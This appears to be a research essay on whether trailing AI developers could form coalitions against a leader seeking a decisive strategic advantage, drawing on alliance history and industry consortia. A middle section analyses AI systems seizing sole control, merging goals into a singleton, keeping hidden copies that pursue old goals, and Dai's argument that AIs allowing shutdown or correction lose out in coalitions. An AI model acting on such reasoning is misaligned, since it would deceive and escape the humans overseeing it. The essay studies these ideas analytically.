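A DSA changes both sides of this comparison. Suppose it is worth 900, or 100 to each of nine members that divide it honestly. A member that tries to seize all of it gives up a guaranteed 100 for a chance at 900, which has a higher expected value if the chance of success is better than one in nine. If it succeeds, the other members can no longer punish it in a later round.

Cooperation can also break down before the decisive advance. If all the members know which advance will be decisive, they have no reason to trust one another at that point, so they have less to lose by cheating at the step before. Uncertainty about the date helps, because a member that cheats too early loses its share of everything still to come. It helps less in a fast takeoff, when the decisive advance could come in any month.

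A member's temptation to seize the whole world depends on what it wants. For someone who wants wealth and safety, a ninth of the world might be worth 80% as much as all of it, so seizure would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 80%. A government that wants to impose a single ideology might place very little value on a ninth. The one-in-nine figure applies only if a member values the whole world nine times as much as a ninth of it, which is seldom true of people but could be true of an AI system with an unlimited goal.

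Having more members helps a coalition in one respect, because a member trying to seize sole control also has to beat eight partners instead of one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that each additional rival makes such an attempt less likely to succeed and retaliation more likely.

### Remedies

Members could contribute in stages, each checking that the others have put in their share before adding more. A member that is cheated then loses only one instalment, and the others notice shirking early. For an all-or-nothing task, members could make their pledges conditional, so that nobody has to contribute until seven members have signed and everyone gets their contribution back if the project falls short. This works for money and computing time but works badly for secrets, because nobody can take back a secret once it is shared.

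Staging doesn't solve the commitment problem if every step strengthens the same host. Suppose the host's chance of winning a struggle rises from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points each. Each step is small, but the guest can add them up. It still compares 0.4 of the prize now with 0.2 at the end, and leaves if it cares mainly about the end. For staging to work, the steps have to give both sides about the same gain in power. They also have to stay small until the end, and AI progress may be uneven.

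Shared custody deals more directly with seizure. The members could encrypt the joint model and divide the key so that nobody can run it unless, say, seven of the nine agree. No single host could then seize it, but seven members could still combine to shut out the other two, as Riker would predict. Any three could also block the model's use by refusing to cooperate, so the leader would need to bribe only three. In general, if k of the nine must agree, k can seize the model and 10 − k can block its use. Lowering k to five would make blocking harder but seizure easier.

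The scheme also assumes that the encrypted copy is the only one. A model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, so the members need hardware that the host can't tamper with. Researchers who understand how the coalition trained the model might be able to train another.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple condition for how much time matters. An attack by the first of two AI systems succeeds if

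attack time < defence time + lag,

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose that a member gets sole use of the joint system, that it would need 30 days to disable its partners, and that they would need 10 days to prepare a defence once they had a comparable system. If they get one within 15 days, they are safe. If it takes them 25, they are not. Shared custody helps by keeping the lag close to zero.

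Outside inspectors could count chips, look for secret training runs and check that members have contributed what they promised. This would reduce free-riding and some of the distrust that comes from private information. However, every member would have to trust the inspectors with its secrets, which adds to the danger of leaks. The inspectors would also have to detect cheating while the other members still had time to respond, and someone would then have to act. Courts could not fill that role against a member that already had a DSA, because they could not enforce a fine or any other order against it.

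Even honest inspection could encourage an attack by showing a member that it is far enough ahead to win. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less likely to attack, since a failed attack could leave it defenceless against a stronger rival. More information makes conflict less likely if the parties can strike binding bargains, but may otherwise make it more likely.

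### Merging goals

Wei Dai proposed a more radical remedy, in which the AI systems themselves would cooperate. The mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they must bargain, enforce contracts and put up with what each doesn't know about the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must make sure that managers and staff work for the good of the new firm.

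Two AI systems might escape both kinds of cost. Suppose that each has a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system wants it. They could build a third system that maximises a weighted average of the two,

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂,

and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would have to verify the new system only once, while they were building it together. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what code an existing AI was running. No partner would be left to cheat, and a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

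If merging worked, it would solve the commitment problem and most free-riding, but it would not settle how to divide the prize. The systems would now bargain over the weights w, and three systems could keep outbidding one another until two of them merged. That deal would be final, so each system would have a reason to merge before the others did.

Averaging can also lead the merged system to neglect one side's goal entirely. Suppose the weights are equal and a given amount of resources produces twice as much of what the second system wants as of what the first wants. The merged system would then get the highest score by spending everything on the second system's goal. The first system would have to anticipate this and insist on a different formula.

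The larger difficulty is that the proposal requires goals that someone can find and check. Today's AI systems are neural networks, and developers can't reliably determine a network's goals from its weights. A system might also keep a hidden copy of itself that pursued its old goals, which a human party to a treaty can't do. Dai suggested that systems unable to merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party confirming the change. But when only two such groups were left, there might be no third party to trust, and the process could stop there.

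In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai wrote that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, or with one that does so on different terms. Developers that kept control of their systems would then be at a disadvantage in forming coalitions. Human members could therefore trust a joint system to keep the bargain only if none of them could alter it afterwards, even to correct a mistake.

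If merging were easy, the leader would benefit too. The leader could merge with three recruits as easily as seven trailing projects could merge with one another, and it would need fewer agreements.

### None, one or several

A coalition whose members pool everything to win and divide a decisive strategic advantage looks unlikely to last. The prize encourages counter-offers, and members who don't hold the joint system have reason to keep something back. Small groups with balanced control are the most likely to last.

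If projects form coalitions to outweigh one another, Riker's principle suggests that they will form two blocs of almost equal strength. In the ten-project example, the winning side has 7 and the losing side 6, whichever side the leader is on. This fits Kokotajlo's forecast of two or three nearly equal coalitions. However, the theory gives little support to three, since any two could gain by combining against the third. Three blocs would last only if something such as hostility between governments kept them apart.

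But a margin of 7 to 6 falls far short of world domination. The table shows how the same example changes if a DSA requires a larger margin over everyone else combined.

| Strength needed | Recruits the leader needs | Trailing projects needed to win without the leader | Refusals that stop the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than everyone else | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Twice everyone else | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Three times everyone else | 6 | Impossible | 4 |

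The more strength a DSA requires, the harder it is for the trailing projects to gain one and the easier it is for them to stop the leader from gaining one. If a DSA takes twice the strength of everyone else, all nine trailing projects would have to unite to gain one, and any of them could hold out for more. Five of them could stop the leader by turning down its offers, without pooling any chips or research.

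A single loose blocking coalition is therefore easier to explain than one that pools its members' work, but it still depends on what the members expect of one another. A project that expects the other eight to refuse the leader's offer can safely refuse too. If it thinks five of them are about to accept, it has good reason to sell first, while the leader still needs recruits and will pay for them.

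## What alliances of states show

States have long had to choose between joining the most powerful state and combining against it. Kokotajlo cited their record when he argued that trailing AI projects would seldom unite. He observed that the second through tenth most powerful states could together defeat the most powerful one but usually don't. The comparison supports his argument only if those nine states could actually win and if they stay apart because combining is hard.

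### The strongest state and the next nine

Together, the nine states ranked just below the United States have a smaller advantage over it than Kokotajlo implied. The table compares the United States with the next nine economies, using International Monetary Fund estimates for 2026, and with the next nine military spenders, using figures from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026).

| Measure | United States | Next nine combined | Ratio |
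|---|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2026 | $32.6 trillion | $51.5 trillion | 1.6 |
| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $1,118 billion | 1.2 |

Market exchange rates understate the nine states' military strength, because soldiers and weapons cost less in countries such as China, Russia and India. Even so, a coalition that outspent the United States by 17% could hardly count on a decisive victory, because it would be attacking a nuclear-armed country, mostly from across an ocean. The four AI projects ranked behind OpenAI had a larger nominal advantage at the end of 2025, when together they had 2.5 times its computing capacity.

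Many of the nine also do not want to defeat the United States. Germany, Britain, France and Japan are among the top ten on both measures, and all four are US treaty allies. If they took the American side, that side would spend $1,287 billion a year and the other five military powers would spend $785 billion. Those five include Russia and Ukraine, which fought each other throughout 2025.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern exponent of balance-of-power theory, held that too much power in the hands of one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others". Randall Schweller quotes this claim in his 1994 article *Bandwagoning for Profit*, but argues that states often join the stronger side because they hope to gain by it. Italy, for example, joined Germany's war against France in June 1940, when France was almost beaten.

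Stephen Walt amended the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states combine against the most threatening state, which need not be the most powerful. A state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack and seems to have aggressive intentions. By these measures, China is more threatening to Japan than the United States is, and Russia is more threatening to Poland. On this view, American allies did form a coalition, but against China or Russia rather than the United States.

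Geography may explain part of this. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson argue that the theory fits Europe, where a state with a strong army threatens its neighbours' land, but not the oceans, where the leading naval power mainly wants access to markets. They are therefore not surprised that no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War.

Other scholars thought states were resisting American power more quietly, a practice they called soft balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth examined the main examples, including Russia's partnerships with China and India and the opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They compared soft balancing with four other explanations for these cases and found no support for it.

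The United States is therefore a poor example of a leader that survives because its rivals can't organise. But the example suggests another problem for AI coalitions, since trailing projects may not feel threatened. A leader that sells useful AI at a fair price and seizes nobody's property looks more like a protector or a supplier than an invader. Its rivals could be strong enough to stop it but see no reason to do so until it was too late.

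### How often balancing has failed

For a long time, most of the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe, where no state achieved lasting dominance over the others. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on eight cases from other places and times, covering more than 2,000 years. Three of them, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), explain the test in a companion book they edited, *The Balance of Power in World History*.

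They asked whether power stayed divided among several states and whether states tried to keep it divided. An alliance counted as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system, and as bandwagoning if it joined that state against a local enemy. States could also balance alone, by building up their own strength or copying the leader's methods. A system counted as dominated if one power had political and military control over most of it.

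The cases come from seven regions, because two of them concern Rome.

| Region and period | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated Persia's invasion |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome dominated |
| India, 600–232 BC | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into the Maurya empire |
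| China, to 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Mesoamerica, from 1400 | The Aztecs dominated until the Spanish conquest |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China dominated, with Korea and Vietnam as formal subordinates |

In six of the seven regions, one power came to dominate the other states. The threatened states had often tried to prevent this. In 853 BC, for instance, a league led by Damascus fought Assyria and then held it off for several years, but later broke up.

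Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons for such failures. States hoped that others would do the fighting. They weren't sure which of several strong states was the real danger, so a move against one could help another. Powerful people resisted reforms that would have strengthened their state but threatened them. And some conquerors were good at governing what they took, so each conquest provided resources for the next, much as a technology gap can be self-reinforcing in Sytsma's model.

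The main objection is that the theory may apply only to Europe and perhaps a few similar systems, as Levy and Thompson argue, in which case failures in ancient India don't refute it. The choice of cases may also favor great empires, since they leave better records than systems that stayed divided. Kaufman and colleagues answer that Waltz and many others presented the theory as true of all periods, and that one can't test such a claim on the continent that inspired it. They also note an explanation for Europe's record that wouldn't reassure anyone trailing a leader: new powers from the edges of the system, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly came in to restore the balance.

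In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 review of four books on the subject, Daniel Nexon concluded that the evidence rules out the strong versions of the theory, but perhaps not a weak one. In the weak version, states feel pressure to respond to a rising power, but they may respond too late or ineffectively. This seems the most that anyone should assume about AI projects.

### Qin and its six rivals

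The Chinese case shows how a leader can keep stronger opponents apart. Seven large states competed in China in the fourth century BC. Qin, the westernmost, became much stronger after 356 BC, when its minister Shang Yang began reforms that registered the population, tied rank to success in battle and let the state raise huge armies.

The other six knew they needed to unite against Qin, and their diplomats promoted a "vertical" alliance, so called because it would have run from north to south along Qin's eastern side. Qin promoted "horizontal" alliances, in which one of the six made its own deal with Qin. Five states attacked Qin together in 318 BC and lost. Between 298 and 296 BC, three of them broke through the pass that guarded Qin and forced it to return some land. A coalition could therefore beat Qin, at least while Qin was only somewhat stronger than its largest rivals.

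Qin's best-known separate deal was a fraud. In 313 BC it offered Chu, the large state to its south-east, 600 *li* of land (a *li* is a few hundred metres) to break its alliance with Qi, a rich state on the coast. Chu broke the alliance, but according to the ancient histories, which probably embellished the story, Qin's envoy then claimed to have promised only six *li*. Chu attacked in anger, without its former ally, and lost the battle and some of its own territory.

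In 284 BC Qin joined four other states in attacking Qi, which had just annexed a smaller neighbour and alarmed the rest. The attack ruined the one state that might have led a lasting coalition against Qin. The other four had reason to fear Qi, but they failed to see that Qin was the greater danger in the long run.

Qin later befriended distant states while it attacked near ones. After five states combined again and defeated it in 247 BC, Qin bribed people at the court of Wei to spread the rumour that the coalition's general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him. Between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered the six states one after another. Qi, the farthest away, gave the others no help and surrendered last.

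Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on China in the 2007 book, argues that a state can exploit the difficulties of a coalition that opposes it. The state can reward individual members for staying out or changing sides, and it can divide each member internally by bribing officials or supporting one faction against another. AI projects may be even easier to divide internally. The leading project could hire the scientist who runs a coalition's joint work, or convince a few large investors in a rival company that the company would earn more as the leader's customer.

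Each deal made the next one easier for Qin, because it kept the land it gained and its rivals had fewer resources to resist with. The states that accepted its terms gained a few years of peace before Qin conquered them.

### Seven coalitions against France

Europe's other powers had more success against France in the wars that followed the Revolution of 1789, but they took more than twenty years to defeat it. Napoleon, who ruled France from 1799, fought most of these wars.

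| Coalition | How it ended |
|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Prussia and Spain made peace in 1795, Austria in 1797 |
| Second, 1798–1802 | Russia withdrew, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Prussia stayed neutral, and Austria made peace after its defeat at Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Napoleon crushed Prussia, and Russia changed sides |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria fought with little help except from Britain, and lost |
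| Sixth, 1813–14 | The allies took Paris, and Napoleon abdicated |
| Seventh, 1815 | Britain and Prussia defeated Napoleon at Waterloo |

Prussia's experience shows that a leader may be willing to break its promises to a weaker partner. After Austerlitz, Napoleon gave Prussia the German state of Hanover, which belonged to the British king. Prussia accepted, and this led to war with Britain. A few months later, Prussia learned that Napoleon was offering to return Hanover to Britain as part of a peace deal. Prussia then fought France with Saxony as its only ally in the field, while Russian help was still far away. It lost its army in October 1806 and had to give up about half its territory the next year.

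By 1813 every major power had made at least one settlement with Napoleon and seen it fail. He had also lost most of the army he took into Russia in 1812. Both changes helped the sixth coalition, because its members were less afraid to fight him and expected less from a separate deal.

The coalition still came close to splitting. Napoleon won several battles in February 1814, and Austria would have left him on the throne. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, persuaded Austria, Prussia and Russia to sign the Treaty of Chaumont in March. Under its terms:

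- each of the four powers would keep 150,000 men in the field
- none would make peace without the others
- Britain would pay the other three £5 million a year, divided equally
- the alliance would last 20 years after the war, and each member would send 60,000 men if France attacked one of them

Earlier treaties had also banned separate peace, but their signatories had broken them. The Treaty of Chaumont bound all four powers to one agreement, set a contribution for each that the others could count, and provided subsidies for members short of money. It also gave them a reason to care about their reputation with one another after the victory. These are sensible ways to deter free-riding and desertion, and AI projects could copy most of them by pledging chips instead of soldiers.

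It is harder to judge how much the treaty achieved. Paris fell about three weeks after the four powers signed it, so it hardly had time to restrain anyone. The partners had agreed to stop Napoleon from dominating Europe, but after his defeat they nearly went to war with each other over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against Russia and Prussia, their own allies. The powers reached a compromise in February, and the four partners renewed their alliance in March, after Napoleon had returned from exile.

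### Who pays for a common defence

An alliance that holds together may still get less from its members than it needs. Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) uses a model to explain why large NATO members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than small ones.

In the model, a force that deters an attack on one ally deters attacks on all of them. Each country treats its allies' defence as free and, counting only the benefit to itself, buys more of its own until another unit would be worth no more than it costs.

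The article's example has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that each unit of defence costs 6, and that when q units already exist, another is worth

10 − q to Little Atlantis and 2(10 − q) to Big Atlantis.

Alone, Little Atlantis would buy four units and Big Atlantis seven. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys seven. Little Atlantis values another unit at only 3, so it buys none but still gets more protection than it had before. The alliance also buys too little, because the eighth unit would be worth more than 6 to the two countries together but neither will pay for it alone.

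In practice, small countries do spend something on defence, partly because a large ally like Big Atlantis is poorer after paying for everyone's defence and so less willing to buy more. But larger allies should still spend a larger share of their income. To test this, Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the share of it they spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0%, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.49. A correlation that high would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

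Portugal was the main exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, largely because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Without Portugal, the correlation rises to 0.73.

Portugal's wars brought it a private benefit that its allies didn't share. Olson and Zeckhauser saw that such benefits make members contribute more. They concluded that allies who distrust one another may keep larger forces, which can leave the alliance stronger. Economists including Todd Sandler later extended this into a broader model in which military spending produces both private and shared benefits. They found that the link between a member's size and its burden weakened after the late 1960s, as NATO came to rely less on American nuclear weapons and more on conventional forces that protected particular places.

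By 2025 the link between size and burden had disappeared. For the twelve of the original 14 countries that are among the 40 largest military spenders in SIPRI's figures, the correlation was 0.65 in 1964 and about −0.2 in 2025. Norway and Denmark each spent 3.3% of their output on defence, more than the United States at 3.1%. Poland, which joined NATO in 1999, spent 4.5%. The main reasons are probably Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies. This is consistent with the original model, since a country near the enemy should value defence more.

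A coalition of AI projects could use private benefits in the same way, by letting each member turn the joint research into its own products. But distrust among members would help the coalition much less than it helps a military alliance. An ally that distrusts its partners still helps them when its tanks face the common enemy, but research that a laboratory keeps secret does nothing for the other members.

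Olson and Zeckhauser also explain why large members tolerate free-riding by small ones. Once a treaty protects everyone, a large ally can't credibly threaten to leave a small one undefended, because the enemy would gain by conquering it. They note that free-riding fades in an all-out war, when countries want as much defence as they can get. Britain, for example, did not reduce its effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew. Members of an AI coalition might behave like this if they believed a leader was months from dominating them, but most would need convincing evidence of that.

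### The atomic partnership

Britain's work with the United States on the atomic bomb is the closest precedent for an AI coalition, because the partners pooled research as well as soldiers. In 1941 Britain was ahead in some respects. A British committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the Americans to make a serious effort. Roosevelt proposed joint work that autumn, but the British hesitated, partly to protect their independence. By early 1943 the American project was far larger, and its managers, who saw little need for British help, cut back what they shared.

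Churchill restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. The two governments promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain let the American president decide how any commercial advantages would be shared after the war. It had little to bargain with by then, because it had missed the chance to negotiate when its contribution was most valuable.

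The agreement gave British scientists access to American laboratories. One of these scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born physicist and communist who had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He reached New York with the British mission in December 1943 and moved to Los Alamos, where the project designed its bombs, in August 1944. British officials had vetted him, and the Americans relied on their word. In 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and historians often estimate that spying saved it one or two years.

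Each partner's security depended on the other's checks. But a purely American project might not have kept the secret either, since Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave the Soviet Union information about the same bomb.

Britain lost its access soon after the war, when the US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 banned the transfer of secret atomic information to any foreign country. The discovery of another British spy in Canada had increased American fears, but Fuchs was not the reason for the ban, because he wasn't exposed until 1950. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill had kept secret. In 1944 the two leaders had also privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials couldn't at first find their copy of that second agreement.

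This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon and Powell describe, but nobody had to plan a betrayal. Leaders changed, the partners' common enemy was gone, and Congress, which had never made the promise, passed a law that broke it. The factories and most of the staff were in the United States, so Britain could do little except protest. In 1948, Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the bomb was used in return for limited technical exchanges.

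Britain still kept what its scientists had learned. It decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, six years after the Act. The United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, once Britain had shown that it could also build a hydrogen bomb alone, which made it a valuable partner again. This is an argument for a laboratory to keep a capable team at home when it joins someone else's AI project, even though its partners will call that free-riding.

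### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

States could try again after a coalition failed, but trailing AI projects might get only one attempt in a takeoff that lasts months. The powers opposed to France failed five times before they succeeded, and between attempts they rebuilt their armies and copied French methods. If each attempt had a one-in-three chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of six would succeed about 91% of the time.

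Power also shifted slowly enough for people to notice. Qin took 135 years from Shang Yang's first reforms to conquer its last rival, and most of its gains were in territory, which other states could see. AI companies can keep their strongest models to themselves for months. A trailing project might not know that the leader had widened its lead, or might suspect the wrong rival, as Qin's neighbours did when they attacked Qi.

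Distance protected states from stronger ones, but it also gave them less reason to unite against one. Persia had to supply an army across the sea to fight the Greeks, and American allies can tolerate American power partly because an ocean separates them from it. Qi felt safe from Qin because other states lay between them. Distance doesn't slow software, so no AI project has a buffer. That ought to make all the trailing projects take the threat from a leader more seriously, but only if they believe it intends to use its AI against them.

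Unlike conquered land, an idea can be used by several rivals at once, so a coalition can lose its advantage without losing a battle. Prussia took about six years to rebuild its army partly on the French model, and the Soviet Union took four years to copy the plutonium bomb. Chinese AI developers have followed some American advances within months. A partner shut out of a joint AI project could recover much sooner than Britain did if it still had its own computers and researchers and the takeoff left it enough time.

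## What alliances of firms and AI developers show

Companies that compete for the same customers sometimes pool their research, which makes them a closer match for AI projects than states in a military alliance. Economists have worked out when such cooperation should increase research and when it should reduce it. They have also followed several alliances long enough to see who ended up in control.

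### When joint research means more research

The standard model comes from a 1988 article by the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin. Two firms that sell the same product each decide how much research to do, then compete for customers. Research that cuts a firm's own cost per unit by x also cuts its rival's by βx. The fraction β is the spillover, which is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if everything does.

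In this market, a cut in a firm's own cost raises its sales twice as much as an equal cut in its rival's cost lowers them. When one firm cuts its cost by x, its rival therefore gains in proportion to 2βx from the leak and loses in proportion to x because it faces a cheaper competitor. The net effect on the rival is proportional to

2β − 1,

which is positive if β is above one half. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores this effect, but two firms that set their budgets together take it into account. If β is above one half, each firm's research helps the other, so they do more of it together than apart. If β is below one half, research mainly takes customers from the other firm, so they agree to do less.

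The following numbers are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose some customers would pay up to 90 more than the initial unit cost, the price falls by 1 with each extra unit sold, and a firm must spend x² to cut its unit cost by x. The table shows how much each firm's own research cuts its unit cost.

| Spillover (β) | Budgets set separately | Budgets set jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.7 | 14.3 |
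| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.8 | 28.1 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 36.0 |

Coalition members that share all their results raise β to 1. If they still set their own budgets, each has good reason to wait for the other's discoveries. If β was 0.2 before they agreed to share, each firm's costs fell by 28, counting what leaked from its rival. After the agreement they fall by only 26, because both firms do much less research. If the firms also set their budgets jointly, costs fall by 72. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang found the same pattern in a similar model in 1992. A coalition that pools results without jointly controlling spending could thus progress more slowly than its members did apart, which is a reason for central control even if nobody is spying.

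The model has no leader outside the agreement, but it is easy to add one. With three firms in the market, a cut in a firm's own cost affects its sales three times as much as an equal cut in either competitor's. If a fraction θ of the members' results reaches the leader, and the leader's own research stays the same, joint budgets raise the members' research when

3β > 1 + θ.

The spillover between members has to exceed only one-third if nothing reaches the leader, and two-thirds if everything does. Members that share everything exceed both thresholds.

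In AI, a high spillover would mean that methods spread quickly through publication, staff moves and distillation. Laboratories would then have too little reason to invest in discoveries that their competitors could soon use, and a joint programme with a common budget could speed up their research. A low spillover would mean that laboratories keep their methods secret. If they agreed on budgets without sharing results, they would probably spend less, since much of their spending only wins customers from one another. Such an agreement would suit a group trying to slow down a race, but not one trying to overtake the leader.

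The model probably makes cooperation in AI look easier than it is. It describes firms selling a product, but in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, each firm's progress would hurt its rivals far more than a lower price does. The spillover would then have to be higher for joint budgets to lead to more research.

### SEMATECH

In 1987, after Japanese companies had taken the lead in memory chips, fourteen American chip makers founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. SEMATECH spent about $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department. Each company paid 1% of its revenue from chips, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Sales are easy to check, so a member could not easily avoid paying its share.

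No company controlled SEMATECH. Its first chief executive was Robert Noyce, one of Intel's founders, and the members sent engineers to its site in Austin, Texas, usually for a year or two. The members had planned to develop complete manufacturing processes together, but they didn't want to show one another their best methods. So the consortium turned to the chipmaking machines they all bought from other companies. It tested these machines and paid American suppliers to improve them. Each company kept its chip designs and production methods private. Companies outside the consortium could eventually buy the better machines too.

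LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris left in 1993. The smaller members had complained that the work on equipment did little for them.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies. They estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year. They concluded that the members had stopped paying separately for the same work. They found no sign that the consortium had committed its members to do more research.

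These savings were a poor reason for taxpayers to subsidize SEMATECH. Similar savings would help a coalition of AI projects only if its members spent them on further research. The calculations of how quickly trailing projects could catch up assume that members replace every duplicated experiment with a new one. SEMATECH's members seem to have kept much of the money instead, although Irwin and Klenow could not measure the effect very precisely because they had only fourteen members and a few years of data to study.

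American chip makers regained the largest share of the world market in the early 1990s, but the SEMATECH consortium was only one of several causes. The United States had also pressed Japan to buy more foreign chips, and Intel was growing quickly by selling processors for personal computers. The consortium never became a single chip company. It gave up federal money in 1996 and later admitted foreign companies, including some it had been set up to compete with.

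### Airbus

The Airbus partnership became a single company and overtook Boeing. Aérospatiale of France and Deutsche Airbus of Germany formed the partnership in 1970 to build airliners, in a market that Boeing and other American companies dominated. CASA of Spain joined in 1971. Boeing tried to recruit British Aerospace to make the wings of its 757, but British Aerospace joined Airbus in 1979 with a 20% share.

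The French and German partners then had 37.9% each, so neither could outvote the rest. Each partner built its own sections of the aircraft, and the central organisation sold the finished planes and looked after customers. The partners shared designs and the risk of failure, but they kept their production costs secret and sold their sections to the partnership at negotiated prices. As an owner, each partner wanted the aircraft to be cheap to build, but as a supplier it wanted a high price for its own sections.

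The French, German and Spanish companies merged into one group in 2000, and in 2001 Airbus became an ordinary company with its own factories and accounts. The group owned 80% of it, and the British partner, by then called BAE Systems, owned 20% until it sold its share in 2006. In 2003, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, 305 to 281.

Trailing companies can therefore combine, resist the leader's offers and pass it. But Airbus took 33 years to pass Boeing, with large repayable loans from governments that had their own reasons for wanting an aircraft industry. Even then it was far from dominant, since Boeing remained almost as large. The slow pace of the business also helped Airbus. A successful airliner sells for decades, so the partners had time for long arguments about who would build what, whereas AI developers replace their best models within months.

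### The Open Handset Alliance

Google announced the Open Handset Alliance in November 2007 with 33 other companies, including the phone makers HTC, LG, Motorola and Samsung. Nokia sold the most smartphones at the time, and Apple had just released the iPhone. Few of the other phone makers could write an operating system as good as Apple's, so Google offered them Android for free.

The members shared Android's published code. Google developed new versions in private before releasing them, and it kept its app store, maps and other services under separate licences. Phone makers kept their own designs and kept competing with one another. They also agreed not to sell phones with incompatible versions of Android. When Acer, a member, prepared to launch a phone in 2012 with software from the Chinese company Alibaba, Google objected that the software was an incompatible version of Android, and Acer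 cancelled the launch.

By 2013 nearly four-fifths of the smartphones sold worldwide ran Android. The alliance had beaten Nokia, but the phone makers had become dependent on Google. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for using its licences to keep phone makers from selling devices with rival versions of Android. An EU court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022 but upheld most of the decision.

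Having a sponsor removed much of the free-rider problem. Google paid for most of the development because it expected to earn the money back from advertising, so the other members only had to adopt the result, but they had little say in what Google did next. A coalition of AI projects with such a sponsor might well overtake the leader, but the sponsor would be the one in a position to gain a DSA.

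### How long cartels last

In a cartel, competitors agree to raise prices or limit output. A research coalition aims to speed up progress rather than reduce competition, but like a cartel, it depends on promises that courts usually won't enforce. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews the research on cartels. Across the studies it covers, cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted more than ten.

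Cheating destroyed some cartels, but less often than textbook theory suggests. New competitors were a bigger problem, as were market changes that made members want to renegotiate their shares. The cartels that lasted tended to have an organisation that could adjust the agreement without a price war.

A dominant producer led some cartels, and a committee led others. Members typically shared sales figures and agreed on prices or quotas, but kept their own technology and factories. Many cartels had outside accountants check the figures, and some made members that sold too much compensate those that sold too little. A few sold everything through a joint office. Cartels thus often centralized control over prices, although the companies stayed separate.

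Five years would be more than enough for a coalition that needed ten months to close a six-month lead. But AI developers would face extreme forms of the problems that most often end cartels. A newcomer such as DeepSeek can approach the frontier within a year or two. The ranking of the leading companies can change in a few months, and members would then have to renegotiate their shares. A project that thinks it is about to win outright also has less to lose by cheating than a cartel member, which expects to keep selling the same product.

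The average may be too high or too low. Researchers know most about cartels that were legal or that the authorities caught. Secret cartels that fell apart after a few weeks left little evidence, and so did any that nobody has discovered.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law treats these kinds of cooperation very differently. In the United States, price-fixing is a crime, while joint research is usually lawful. Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, three years before the founding of SEMATECH. Under the Act, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Partners who notify the government of their venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, rather than the usual triple damages. Congress extended these protections to joint production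 in 1993. The European Union automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%.

These rules favour a coalition of small laboratories over one that includes the leader. They give little protection to an agreement not to sell to the leader, which a court could treat as an illegal boycott, or to exchanges of price and customer information that the research doesn't require. The embargo that Kokotajlo thought a coalition would need is therefore legally riskier than the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already faced antitrust concerns over their safety work, including a planned standards body, though this involves much less cooperation than merging their research would.

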